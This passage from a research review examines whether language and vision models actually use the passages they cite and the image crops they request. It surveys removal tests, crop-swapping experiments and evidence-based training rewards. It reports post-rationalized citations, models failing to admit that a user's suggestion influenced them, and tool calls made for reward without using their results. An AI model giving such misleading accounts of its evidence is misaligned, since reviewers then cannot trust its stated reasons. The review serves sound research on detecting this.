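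The agents had also learned to search over several turns, but here they received five fixed passages and had to answer at once. This gave every model the same evidence but prevented the agents from searching, as they were trained to do. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of QAMPARI questions, against 37% for the base model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The result therefore applies to citing from given passages and may not hold when an agent chooses its own.

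### Citations that stay put

On Natural Questions, the base model did not follow the planted words for 319 of 371 claims, but this does not show that those 319 citations were faithful. Some are included only because no sentence in the new answer matched the original claim closely enough. More importantly, a model could answer from memory, read all five passages carefully and cite the one that best supports its answer. It would ignore four stray words in a Batman plot summary and pass the test, even though its citation was post-rationalized.

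*How Do LLMs Cite?* gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. In it, van Dort and Heuss examined the internal computation of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" They ran each question once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching, and measured how this changed the model's preference between starting a citation and ending the sentence.

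Whether the model cited the document depended heavily on whether the document mentioned the thing named in the question, here Uganda. Changing the model's internal values at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question's text was identical in both runs. The internal values at the answer word, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the process that determines whether the model cites may run in parallel with the one that writes the answer.

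If a model answers and cites through separate processes, a citation can stay on a good passage simply because the passage is about the right subject. But separate processes don't mean the answer came from memory, because the same document could supply the answer and trigger the citation. The evidence comes from one small model and mostly from single-fact questions with a fixed sentence pattern.

### Removing passages

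A removal test addresses the answer itself. If a passage produced the answer, the model should be less likely to give that answer without it. The simplest version, called leave-one-out, removes each passage in turn. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed a version that removes many at once:

1. The model answers a question from a text, which software splits into sources, usually sentences.
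2. Software deletes a random half of the sources, on average, and computes the probability that the model would give its original answer from the rest. It repeats this with new random selections, typically 32 times.
3. It converts each probability *p* to log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), called a logit, which can take any value and is therefore easier to model with a straight line.
4. It fits a linear formula that predicts the logit from which sources were present. The weight of each source is its score. The fitting method, LASSO, pushes most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sources.

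In one example with 98 sentences about Antarctica, 32 such deletions were enough to identify two sentences as the main sources of the answer. The scores can also expose bad influences, such as malicious instructions, that a test of support could easily miss. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid such instructions in a text and the model followed them, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

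Suppose a judge answers "89706" with a probability of 0.95 when page 5 is in its input and 0.10 when it isn't. The logits are 2.94 and −2.20, so the page's score, which is the difference between them, is about 5.14. If the judge also learned the zip code in training, the probability without the page might be 0.93, and the score would drop to about 0.36. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a supporting source can get a low score for this reason. A low score shows that the judge could answer without the page, but the judge may still have used it.

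Researchers can test models on invented facts to keep them from answering from memory. *MemoReason* (2026) describes benchmarks that use fictitious or deliberately altered documents. It warns that a fictitious dataset may also differ in difficulty from the real one, so a lower score may not be due to the lack of memorized facts. These tests also measure how a model uses documents in general, so they can't establish whether it used the cited passage for a particular verdict.

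Removal tests can also show how well a model's own citations match what influenced its answer. In *OmniTrace*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to support its answers about long documents by citing passages and images from a set of 15 per question. Hiding the two items that the model cited lowered the log-probability of its answer by 0.18 more per token than hiding two random ones. Hiding the two that leave-one-out ranked highest lowered it by 0.37 more than random. For single sentences, with one item hidden, the results were much closer, at 0.35 for the model's citations and 0.40 for leave-one-out. Leave-one-out has an advantage here because it chooses items by the same effect that the test measures. The model's citations were therefore far from arbitrary, but they missed some of what mattered to the answer as a whole.

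### When two passages give the same fact

Suppose that page 13 also gives the zip code 89706, and that the judge hasn't memorized it.

| Pages left in the input | Probability of "89706" | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Only page 5 | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Only page 13 | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Neither | 0.10 | −2.20 |

Leave-one-out gives both pages a score of zero, because removing either one changes nothing. A reader might conclude that the judge answered from memory, although it can't answer reliably without at least one of the pages. A linear formula like ContextCite's does better but splits the credit between them. Ignoring LASSO's adjustments, page 5's score is the average logit when the page is included minus the average when it is removed. That comes to 2.94 − (2.94 − 2.20)/2 = 2.57, half of the 5.14 it would get if it were the only source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that their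 linear formula may fail when many sources contain the same information, and suggest checking its predictions on deletions that weren't used to fit it.

Repeated facts are common in real documents. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined questions from *MMLONGBENCH-DOC*, the benchmark that supplied the documents for ARM-Thinker's tests. In their main sample, 19.5% of the questions involved a fact that the document also stated outside the locations marked as the answer's source. This repetition was most common in financial reports because the same figure often appears in several statements.

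Yuan and colleagues then asked the questions again with the relevant text covered, first at only the marked location and then at every location they had found. The table includes only questions that a model had answered correctly with nothing covered.

| Model | Questions with copies | Still correct, marked location covered | Still correct, all locations covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% |
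| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76% | 20% |

For 41–56% of these answers, depending on the model, covering one location made no difference but covering them all made the answer wrong. A test that removes one passage would miss the document's influence in these cases. The samples are small, and Yuan and colleagues selected them to contain copies, so the percentages don't apply to documents in general. Answers that stayed correct with every location covered didn't necessarily come from memory. In a comparison set of facts with no known copies, GPT-6.1 Sol still answered 19 questions correctly after the researchers covered the marked text, but for 14 of them, the fact was still visible somewhere.

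ContextCite split the credit among the copies, much as in the zip code calculation. When Yuan and colleagues ran it with the text-only model, the marked passage received about a third of its usual score if the document contained copies. Together, all the copies scored about as high as a single passage without copies.

Removing every copy of a fact shows whether the answer depends on it, but not which copy the model used. If pages 5 and 13 both give the zip code and the model cites page 5, no combination of deletions can confirm that it used page 5 and not page 13. This hardly matters to a reviewer, since both pages support the answer. But removal tests can't always establish that a particular cited passage produced the answer, even when the model clearly relied on its documents.

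### Whether influence matters if the passage proves the claim

Readers don't need this testing for a fact that one passage settles, such as the zip code or the actor who played the Joker, because the passage itself gives them good reason to accept the claim. If the model cites an unaltered Batman plot summary instead, they can see that it doesn't support the claim without testing whether it influenced the answer.

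*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes sources that support an output from sources that caused it, and argues that some uses need both. If a model drafts a legal document, a lawyer needs sources confirming that the draft follows local law. The lawyer may also need to know which training documents the draft borrowed from, because small changes of wording and context matter in law. Worledge and colleagues add that supporting sources don't explain why a model made an error, so they give developers little help in correcting it.

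The objection is weakest when a judgment requires weighing many pieces of evidence. Suppose a system predicts that a drug will fail in a clinical trial and cites five passages about weak early results and side effects. Each passage may be accurate and count against the drug, yet none proves that the trial will fail, and another five might have supported the opposite prediction. A reviewer who checks every citation must still trust that the system weighed the evidence. If it instead recognized the drug's name and remembered how the trial ended, its prediction would be right for this drug, but its record on past trials would not show how reliable its predictions are for new drugs. Those predictions might come with equally convincing citations.

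*Identity or Evidence?* (2026) reports results that fit this pattern. It tested AI agents on predicting clinical outcomes and compared their scores with and without identifying names. With the names hidden, the agents could not recover the original score from the remaining evidence. Results from a separate memory test were consistent with the models having access to recorded outcomes. The paper covers one benchmark and doesn't estimate how common the problem is elsewhere.

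Deleting evidence is a poor test for such judgments. If five passages all count against the drug, removing one may not change the prediction, even if the system weighed all five. *Identity or Evidence?* concludes that deletion alone can't establish that a model used the content of its evidence. It recommends comparing results with identities hidden and including a positive control, a change that should affect the score. For example, a researcher could replace the reports of weak early results with reports of strong ones. If the system still predicted failure with the same confidence, it would probably not be responding to those reports.

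Sometimes a reader wants to know that a piece of information had no influence. If a doctor suggests a diagnosis and a model agrees, the agreement is a second opinion only if the model would have given the same diagnosis without the suggestion. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models correctly report whether a user's suggested answer influenced them, using trivia and common-misconception questions. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it saw the suggestion but in at most one of four attempts without it. If the model gave that answer in at least three of the four, they counted the suggestion as not influential.

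Zhou and colleagues tested eleven frontier models, and nine of them acknowledged only 1–31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions classed as "not influential". Zhou and colleagues caution that this label means only that the answer didn't measurably change, since a suggestion can reinforce an answer the model would have given anyway. They did not run this comparison of frontier models on retrieved passages, but the results are a reason not to rely on a model's own account of whether a passage influenced its answer.

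Showing that the cited passages influenced a judgment doesn't show that the judgment is sound. The system predicting the drug trial could respond to all five passages and still give too much weight to a minor side effect or leave out a large study with good results. A reviewer deciding about that one drug may learn more from seeing the omitted study than from a test of influence. The test matters more to someone deciding whether to rely on the system for the next hundred drugs, because it shows whether the system's predictions change when the evidence does.

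## Testing whether a crop produced the answer

Crops are harder to test than passages, because the model normally has the whole picture in its input as well. If only page 5 contains the zip code, removing that page removes the zip code from the input, but removing an enlarged view of a glove leaves the glove in the original photograph. Checking that the crop contains the glove doesn't show that the crop produced the answer either.

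In one example from *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked DeepEyes, one of the small open models trained to crop, whether a glove was rubber, cotton, Kevlar or leather. DeepEyes wrote that gloves for food preparation are commonly rubber and that it would zoom in to confirm. The researchers sent back a rectangle of random colored dots instead of the crop. DeepEyes then wrote that the glove was "indeed" flexible, with a smooth texture like rubber, and chose rubber. Its text reads like a successful check, although the returned image showed no glove.

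### Three paths to an answer

Wang and colleagues describe a run as a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Its elements are the image *I*, the question *Q*, the tool call *T*, the returned crop *O* and the answer *Y*. Influence can reach the answer by three paths:

- Directly from the image and question (*I*, *Q* → *Y*). The model reads the full picture.
- Through the crop (*T* → *O* → *Y*). The call selects a region, and what the crop shows affects the answer.
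- Through the call alone (*T* → *Y*). Writing "let's zoom in to confirm that it's rubber" may make the model surer of rubber, whatever comes back.

A crop is causally faithful evidence only if the crop itself has some influence on the answer. To separate this influence from other effects of using the tool, Wang and colleagues intervened at three levels. The policy intervention removes the tool, the trajectory intervention replaces every crop in a run, and the step intervention replaces a single crop while keeping everything before it fixed. They tested six open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on five benchmarks about small details in large images.

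### Returning the wrong crops

In the trajectory intervention, software answered each crop request with a piece of the same size from a random place in the same picture. The model could then ask again, up to 12 calls in total. A run that reached the limit without an answer counted as wrong. The table shows results for the 191 questions of V*.

| Model | Accuracy, no tool | Accuracy, real crops | Accuracy, wrong crops | Calls per question, real / wrong crops | Runs at the limit, wrong crops |
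|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0.9 / 0.9 | 0% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 2.1 / 9.1 | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 1.1 / 6.5 | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 1.1 / 6.5 | 59.2% |

DeepEyes called its tool about once per question and did just as well with irrelevant crops, which is good evidence that the crops contributed little to its accuracy. Thyme's scores also barely changed, but this is much weaker evidence because Thyme called its tool only about once in ten questions, so wrong crops could have affected only a small part of its answers.

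Mini-o3 and the two Qwen3-VL models lost between 48 and 64 points. Their outputs often indicated that something was wrong. On the glove question, Mini-o3 generated text saying it seemed to have missed the glove, then tried a different rectangle. Every new request also returned a random piece, so many runs used up their calls without producing an answer.

Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the test, requiring models to answer immediately when they reached their limit. Accuracy rose to 73.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B, 69.6% for Qwen3-VL-4B and 36.6% for Mini-o3. Missing answers explain most of the loss for the Qwen models and a smaller part for Mini-o3.

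The loss that remains is still a poor measure of how much the real crops helped. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 18.1 points lower with wrong crops and a forced answer than with real crops, but only 6.9 points lower with no tool. The model had the full picture both with wrong crops and with no tool, so the wrong crops, or the long series of failed attempts, must have caused the other 11.2 points of loss. The experiment does show that these models respond to what the tool returns.

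Accuracy also depended on the kind of wrong image. When the tool returned plain black rectangles, Qwen3-VL-8B was still 61.8% accurate, about twice its score with random crops. On the glove question, it output an apology for a display problem and went back to the original photograph. A natural-looking crop of the wrong place is harder to recognize as a fault.

### Visual Evidence Gain

Replacing every crop changes the model's later calls as well, so it can't show what one crop contributed. The step intervention avoids this by stopping the run and measuring the model's preference among the answer options. Software takes the text up to a given point, adds the marker that opens an answer, and reads the probability of each option. The measure is the gap between the correct option and its closest rival:

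gap = P(correct option) − P(most likely wrong option)

The gap runs from −1, when the model is certain of a wrong answer, to 1, when it is certain of the right one. Wang and colleagues measure it before the call, after the call with the real crop, and after the same call with a wrong crop. They then compute two gains and subtract:

- gain with the real crop = gap after the real crop − gap before the call
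- gain with a wrong crop = gap after the wrong crop − gap before the call
- Visual Evidence Gain (VEG) = gain with the real crop − gain with a wrong crop

Suppose the gap for the glove question is 0.20 before the call, 0.70 after the real crop and 0.55 after a crop of a wall. The gains are 0.50 and 0.35, so VEG is the difference, 0.15. Someone who saw only the rise from 0.20 to 0.70 would credit the crop with more than three times its contribution. The text of the call is the same in both versions, so its effect cancels out. The gap before the call also cancels out, so VEG equals the gap after the real crop minus the gap after the wrong one.

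The next table gives averages over all calls on V*. "Near zero" means a VEG between −0.01 and 0.01, and "already sure" means the gap was above 0.95 before the call.

| Model | Gain, real crop | Gain, wrong crop | VEG | Calls with VEG near zero | Calls when already sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 | 81% | 37% |
| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 | 29% | 21% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 | 56% | 64% |

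DeepEyes's preference for the right answer rose by 0.412 after a call, but it also rose by 0.359, or 87% as much, when the crop showed the wrong place, a difference of only 0.053. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the rise was 0.200 with real crops and, on average, 0.001 with wrong ones, so almost all of its gain came from what the real crops showed. The difference is 0.199, which the paper gives as 0.198 because it rounds after subtracting.

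Wang and colleagues attribute DeepEyes's gain of 0.359 with wrong crops to the tool call itself, but part of it may come from how the gain was measured. The measurement before the call forces the model to answer when it was about to use a tool, and the model may be more ready to answer once the tool has returned something. This doesn't affect VEG, which compares two measurements taken after the call.

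The paper also describes DeepEyes as "structurally inactive", which is a little too strong. When the model wasn't already sure of the right answer, its average VEG was 0.10, and 13% of all its calls had a substantial VEG. Separating the calls this way matters more for Qwen3-VL-8B, whose VEG averaged about 0 when it was already sure of the right answer and 0.55 when it wasn't. An average over all calls hides how much this model's crops mattered when it needed them.

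### Sorting whole runs

Wang and colleagues then put each run on V* into one of four groups:

- No call: the model never used the tool.
- Calling without looking: the gap was already above 0.95 before the first call, or no crop in the run had a VEG of at least 0.01.
- Looking without planning: at least one crop helped, but the model kept calling after its gap had passed 0.95, or it used up its calls.
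- Calibrated: at least one crop helped, and the model stopped in time.

| Model | No call | Calling without looking | Looking without planning | Calibrated | Accuracy gain from the tool, in points | Part of the gain from calibrated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1% | 58.6% | 4.2% | 24.1% | +4.4 | +3.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2% | 70.7% | 3.1% | 20.9% | +6.9 | +7.6 |
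| Mini-o3 | 10.5% | 34.6% | 9.9% | 45.0% | +5.5 | +3.3 |

A group's contribution to the overall gain is its share of the runs times the average change in accuracy with the tool. Qwen3-VL-8B's calibrated runs made up 20.9% of the total and were 36.2 points more accurate with the tool than without it, so they contributed 0.209 × 36.2 = 7.6 points. The other groups together lost 0.7 points, leaving an overall gain of 6.9. Wang and colleagues call this the illusion of visual tool use, because the higher average makes the tool appear to help broadly when most of the improvement comes from a minority of runs. They found a similar pattern on a second benchmark, HR-Bench 4K.

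The concentration results partly from how the groups are defined. A run counts as calibrated only if the model was not already nearly certain of the right answer at the start and a crop moved it toward that answer. Those are the runs in which a tool has a chance to help. The group sizes are more informative, but "calling without looking" covers several different behaviors.

A model that is sure of the right answer goes into that group because a crop can hardly raise a gap that is already above 0.95. The rule uses only the gap before the first call, so the model is put there however it treats the crop. It may be using the crop to check its answer, as a person might look again at a house number they think they have read correctly. Such a check can matter even when the answer stays the same, because the model might have changed its answer if the crop had contradicted it. A crop of an unrelated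 place can't test this because it doesn't contradict the answer.

The results with wrong crops suggest that Qwen3-VL-8B often does use its crops. On V*, 70.7% of its normal runs count as calling without looking. But when the crops were wrong, it kept requesting crops until it reached the limit on 59.2% of the questions. The two results must overlap on at least 29.9% of the questions. A model that ignored its crops would have had no reason to request more, and DeepEyes, which has a similar share of normal runs that count as calling without looking, never requested another crop after a wrong one.

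The group also includes runs in which a crop misled the model. If the only crop lowers the gap by 0.4 compared with a wrong crop, its VEG is −0.4. That is below 0.01, so the run counts as not looking, even though the crop had a large influence. In Qwen3-VL-8B's incorrect runs, the VEG of the best crop averaged −0.43. The absolute value of VEG measures influence in either direction.

The written reasoning gives some independent support for the grouping. The model had already stated its final answer before the call in about 58% of the runs labeled as calling without looking, compared with about 28% of calibrated runs.

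### Training a model that never sees its crops

If crops add little, a model might learn to use the tool equally well without ever receiving them. Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* with a method called TextCall. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 65,000 recorded runs in which a model crops images or runs code. One copy learned from the unaltered runs. For the TextCall copy, they replaced every returned image with a short notice that the image output had been skipped, in both training and testing. Both copies could see the original picture.

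If crops are swapped after training, a model trained to work with useful crops may fail because the situation is unfamiliar, as Mini-o3's endless retries suggest. TextCall avoids this problem because its model was not trained to work with useful crops.

| Benchmark | Untrained model, no tools | Trained with returned images | Trained with TextCall |
|---|---|---|---|
| V* | 80.6% | 78.5% | 78.0% |
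| HR-Bench 4K | 71.3% | 69.3% | 73.1% |
| HR-Bench 8K | 68.6% | 64.4% | 67.5% |
| MMStar | 62.8% | 61.3% | 62.7% |
| CV-Bench 2D | 75.5% | 73.4% | 72.3% |
| CV-Bench 3D | 84.8% | 72.2% | 73.7% |
| Average | 73.9% | 69.8% | 71.2% |

TextCall did better than ordinary training on four of these six core tests and lost the other two by about a point or less. Shao and colleagues conclude that the returned images were unnecessary, which holds for this comparison. But the untrained model did better than both when it answered directly, on average and on five of the six tests. When forced to use tools, the untrained model averaged only about 61%. Training mostly recovered the accuracy lost this way, so the crops could have added little benefit.

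Shao and colleagues propose that the useful part of a tool call is its text, which states where to look and what to find. They gave Gemini 3 Flash 1,000 questions from the training data. It answered 51.2% correctly from the question alone, 73.5% with the picture added, 73.1% with the text of the first reasoning step and tool call added instead, and 79.4% with both. This result can't show that the text replaces a crop, because the picture was the original image and not the returned crop. The text also came from a model that had seen the picture, so it may have described what the picture showed. Shao and colleagues checked that the tool code rarely contained the final answer, but they report no such check for the reasoning.

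Shao and colleagues' other experiments fit the proposal poorly. They trained smaller versions with parts of the text removed. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 73.1% with the full text, 66.3% with reasoning but no crop code, and 61.8% with crop code but no reasoning. With both removed it was 71.6%, higher than with either part alone. Shao and colleagues explain that this last model had nothing to learn from the calls and fell back on answering directly. That is plausible, and it suggests that much of the accuracy was there before any training with tools. In a separate experiment, training with coordinates shuffled between examples worked as well as training with the right ones, so the coordinates added no useful information about location.

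During further reinforcement learning, the copy that received images stopped calling tools by step 300, while the TextCall copy still called them on 75% of test questions at step 800. Each result comes from a single run. The first copy may have stopped because direct answers earned the same reward in fewer steps.

Shao and colleagues recommend TextCall as the default where images add nothing, because it cut the average response time by 29% when the tool still ran and 46% when it didn't. The drawback for human review is that the evidence trail would contain a rectangle's coordinates but no picture. Software could crop the image to that rectangle, and the crop might well support the answer, but the model would never have seen the enlarged view.

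### Tool use and general learning

A model trained with a crop tool can also get better at reading images in general. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, separated the two by testing a model with and without the tool at 21 points during training. At each point, they split the improvement since the start:

change with the tool = change without the tool + change in the difference between the two

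For example, suppose accuracy rises from 50% to 62% without the tool and from 52% to 66% with it. Of the 14-point improvement with the tool, 12 points also appear without it. The other 2 come from the tool's advantage growing from 2 points to 4.

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had no earlier training with this tool, and Qwen3-VL-8B, which had. They added up the sizes of both parts over all of training. The tool part made up 30% of the total for Qwen2.5-VL and 22% for Qwen3-VL. These figures count increases and decreases alike, so they don't mean that the tool supplied 22% of Qwen3-VL's improvement. That model's advantage from using the tool shrank, because its accuracy grew faster without the tool than with it.

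A control experiment supports the view that most of the learning was general. Ma and colleagues trained the same models without any tool and compared them with the tool-trained models, testing both without the tool. Qwen2.5-VL reached 64.4% accuracy after training without the tool and 63.6% after training with it. For Qwen3-VL, the figures were 67.8% and 68.1%.

Access to a tool can correct an answer that a model would get wrong without it, or spoil one that the model would get right. Over training, both models spoiled fewer answers but improved little at using the tool to answer questions they still couldn't answer alone. Ma and colleagues describe this as learning to coexist with the tool without mastering it.

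They also manually reviewed questions that Qwen2.5-VL failed both before and after training, with or without the tool. The model had made a crop in 99 of these cases. The crop showed the wrong place in 52, and in 37 it contained enough evidence but the model still answered incorrectly. In the other 10, the target was too small or unclear even when enlarged. In 82 of 100 sampled cases without a crop, the reviewers thought the model should have made one.

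Ma and colleagues collected the 269 cases in which a tool call corrected a wrong answer, and asked two doctoral students and Gemini 3 Pro whether the crop had helped in the way a person would expect. The raters agreed that it had in 93% of Qwen3-VL's cases and 63% of Qwen2.5-VL's. They judged only how the runs looked, without any swapped crops, but the result fits the high VEG that Wang and colleagues found for Qwen3-VL-8B when the model was uncertain.

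In their ICML 2026 position paper, *Your VLM May Not Be Thinking with Interleaved Images*, Yang, Zhu and Huang argue that current vision-language models seldom think with the images that tools add to their reasoning. They attribute most of the gains to fine-tuning, which improves the text that the models produce. They ask developers to include simple tests that remove the added images, and call for new benchmarks and more informative tools. Ma and colleagues' results support the claim about where the gains come from, but don't show that models ignore their crops. Qwen3-VL apparently averaged 61.2% with the tool and 53.0% without it before this round of training began, so a model can learn little more about a tool during training and still depend on it.

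### Models that follow altered images

In *See2Think*, Yan, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested larger models on a wider set of tasks and found much more dependence on intermediate images. Their benchmark has 1,200 questions about diagrams, computer-generated 3D scenes and real-world situations. To remove questions that don't need the picture, they had one model describe each image and a second model try to answer from the description alone. They dropped any question that the second model answered correctly in at least three of five attempts.

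The experiment compared four settings. In the first, the model reasons in text about the original image. In the second, it also plans visual actions, such as marking an object or cropping a region, but these aren't carried out. In the third, a separate image editor carries out the actions and returns the result. In the fourth, the editor changes something important to the question and returns a natural-looking image.

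| Model | Text only | Actions planned | Actions carried out | Altered images | 3D scenes, carried out / altered | Answers that changed with altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 48.0% | 44.6% | 42.3% | 52.5% / 47.5% | 52% |
| o3 | 43.5% | 40.8% | 43.8% | 39.3% | 67.5% / 48.0% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0% | 58.2% | 56.2% | 53.9% | 77.5% / 64.5% | 33% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7% | 37.2% | 35.7% | 34.8% | 57.0% / 40.0% | 54% |

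Altered images lowered accuracy on 3D scenes by 5 to 19.5 points, or 13.6 on average. In one example, false markers changed o3's count of objects from 2 to 5, which could not have happened if o3 had ignored its intermediate images. Average accuracy on diagrams hardly changed.

The share of changed answers is less conclusive because models often answer a hard question differently on a second attempt, and the published figures don't separate these changes from the effect of the altered image. A second run with the correct images would provide a control, much as Khan and Bhuyan's runs without planted words did for citations.

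The alterations also varied in quality. People inspected 120 of them and found that only 68 at least partly met every requirement, such as making a relevant change and leaving the rest of the image the same. In those 68 cases, the number of correct answers fell from 29 to 23, an 8.8-percentage-point drop in accuracy. This agrees with the main result but is based on very few questions.

Yan and colleagues emphasize that a model can depend on an image without benefiting from it. Altering its images lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy, yet the model did best with no intermediate images. Poor image editing may partly explain this. A judge model gave the requested actions average relevance scores of 0.96 to 0.99 out of 1, but scored the editor's execution at only 0.59 to 0.63. An editor can mark the wrong object, while a crop tool copies pixels exactly.

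Yan and colleagues also had the judge score whether the model's later text used the returned image, which is roughly what a careful reader would check. On 3D scenes, the score predicted how much the model depended on the images. Altering them lowered performance by 3.5 points when the text seemed not to use them, 10.3 when it seemed to use them weakly, and 15.5 when it clearly seemed to use them. Diagrams and real-world questions showed no such clear relationship. Text that appears to use an image is therefore useful evidence that the image influenced the answer on some tasks, but very weak evidence on others.

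### When the crop matters

These studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they tested different models on different tasks. DeepEyes, Thyme, Pixel-Reasoner and Mini-o3 all started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, yet the effect of wrong crops on their V* scores ranges from none to a loss of 64 points. The starting model therefore doesn't determine whether crops matter, and the later training probably does. Shao and colleagues chose Qwen2.5-VL-7B for TextCall because Qwen3-VL had already learned to use image tools. This made the experiment cleaner, but their main result doesn't cover models with this earlier training.

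How much crops affect a single model's accuracy depends on the task. Wrong crops lowered Pixel-Reasoner's accuracy by 2.1 points on V* and by 15.1 on MME-RealWorld-Lite. Access to the cropping tool raised Mini-o3's accuracy by 5.5 points on V* and by 21.3 on VisualProbe, where it answered a third of the questions correctly without the tool.

Much of this probably depends on whether the full image already contains what the model needs. All six models in the audit answered at least 80% of V* correctly without a tool, so crops could help with at most a fifth of the questions. *Thinking Once Is Enough* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined models' internal processing to see whether small details survive when a model takes in a large image. A model turns the image into many small pieces of data. Models answered better when they kept only the pieces covering the target than when they kept the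 same number of random pieces. Removing only the target's pieces reduced accuracy.

The detail was therefore often present but got lost among the rest of the image. Mao and colleagues had the software find the pieces most relevant to the question and pass them to the later layers with a rough summary of the background. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average on three benchmarks from 72.5% to 79.1% without any cropping. They note that the method can't recover a detail the model never took in, and that cropping remains useful in those cases.

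The chart questions in Yasser and Abrams's test may be such a case, since a crop tool helped Claude Fable 5 far more there than it helped any model in Wang and colleagues' audit. But nobody replaced the real crops with wrong ones in that test. A more direct experiment would shrink the same pictures to several sizes and return both real and wrong crops at each size. If crops matter because they restore lost detail, the advantage of real crops over wrong ones should grow as the picture the model starts with gets smaller.

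The tests also have practical limits. The studies that trained models or swapped their images all used open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, except for Yan and colleagues' experiment. Most of the evidence concerns cropping, and a model may treat other tool outputs, such as a measured length or a line of text, differently. Wang and colleagues suggest how to adapt their method to such outputs, for example by replacing text that a tool read from one region with text from another.

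With closed models, researchers can swap an image whenever they run the tool themselves, as Yan and colleagues did with GPT-5.5. But they can't compute VEG, because it requires the probability of each answer option at a chosen point in the run, which Wang and colleagues note that models such as o3 don't provide. VEG also requires the correct answer, which a reviewer of a new judgment doesn't have. Someone checking a single live judgment could return a different crop and see whether the answer changes. As with repeated passages, an unchanged answer would be ambiguous, because the full picture may show the same detail.

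## Training models to use the evidence they cite

A model can fetch relevant evidence and still answer without using it. Several research teams attribute this to training rewards and have tried rewarding models for their evidence as well as their answers. Some of these rewards test only whether the evidence is relevant. Others test whether the answer depends on it, which comes closer to causal faithfulness but is harder to measure.

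### Three attempts under three rewards

Suppose a model has to name the color of an umbrella in a large street photograph. It makes three attempts and gives the right answer, "red", each time. The table shows each attempt's reward under three invented schemes, followed by its advantage, which is the reward minus the average reward of the three attempts under that scheme. A right answer earns 1 under every scheme. The tool bonus adds 0.5 for any crop, and the evidence reward adds 0.5 for a crop that contains the umbrella.

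| Attempt | Outcome reward | With tool bonus | With evidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops the umbrella and reads the color | 1 / 0 | 1.5 / +0.17 | 1.5 / +0.33 |
| Crops a wall and guesses | 1 / 0 | 1.5 / +0.17 | 1 / −0.17 |
| Guesses without cropping | 1 / 0 | 1 / −0.33 | 1 / −0.17 |

The outcome reward gives all three attempts the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. If a fourth attempt answered "blue", training would reinforce the other three equally. The tool bonus reinforces cropping the wall as much as cropping the umbrella, and a pointless crop is easier to learn because it takes no skill. ARM-Thinker has the same weakness because it gives a bonus for a right verdict with any successful tool call.

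Only the evidence reward favors the attempt in which the model looked at the umbrella. But it would also give 1.5 to a model that guessed "red" from the full photograph, cropped the umbrella and ignored the crop.

### A hypothesis about outcome rewards

Hou and colleagues, who built CodeV, point out that current rewards depend mostly on the final answer or on whether the model called a tool. They suspect this is why models crop the wrong parts of images and ignore what their tools return. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, similarly blame rewards that encourage models to include crops, whether or not the crops are correct.

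This is plausible but unproven. To test it, researchers would have to train copies of one model on the same data with different rewards, then swap the crops in each copy and compare the effects, for example by Visual Evidence Gain. Both teams instead ran their swapping tests on their own finished model and on DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, which other developers had trained with different data and methods.

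Some results suggest that the hypothesis needs refining. When Hou and colleagues trained a copy of their model for accuracy alone, it increasingly answered in text without using any tools. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) reports the same pattern on medical images and questions about 3D space, where models gradually stopped using tools while their accuracy rose. Rewarding only the outcome may therefore lead models to skip gathering evidence more often than to gather it and ignore it. Tool calls whose results go unused may come from the bonus that developers add to keep models using tools. In the *Diversity Over Frequency* experiments, rewarding tool use led to many more calls but only marginal gains in accuracy.

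But removing the tools completely made the models worse. The paper's explanation is that a model that explores varied image regions early in training learns to reason better, even if it later stops cropping. If that is right, developers could have a good reason to train with a tool even when it leaves reviewers little useful evidence.

Post-rationalization may also come from the base model and persist through outcome training. The search agents that Khan and Bhuyan tested post-rationalized at about the same rate as their base model.

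### CodeV's reward for useful crops

CodeV's training method, Tool-Aware Policy Optimization, adds a score for what the model's code returns:

reward = *w*₁ × answer score + *w*₂ × average tool score

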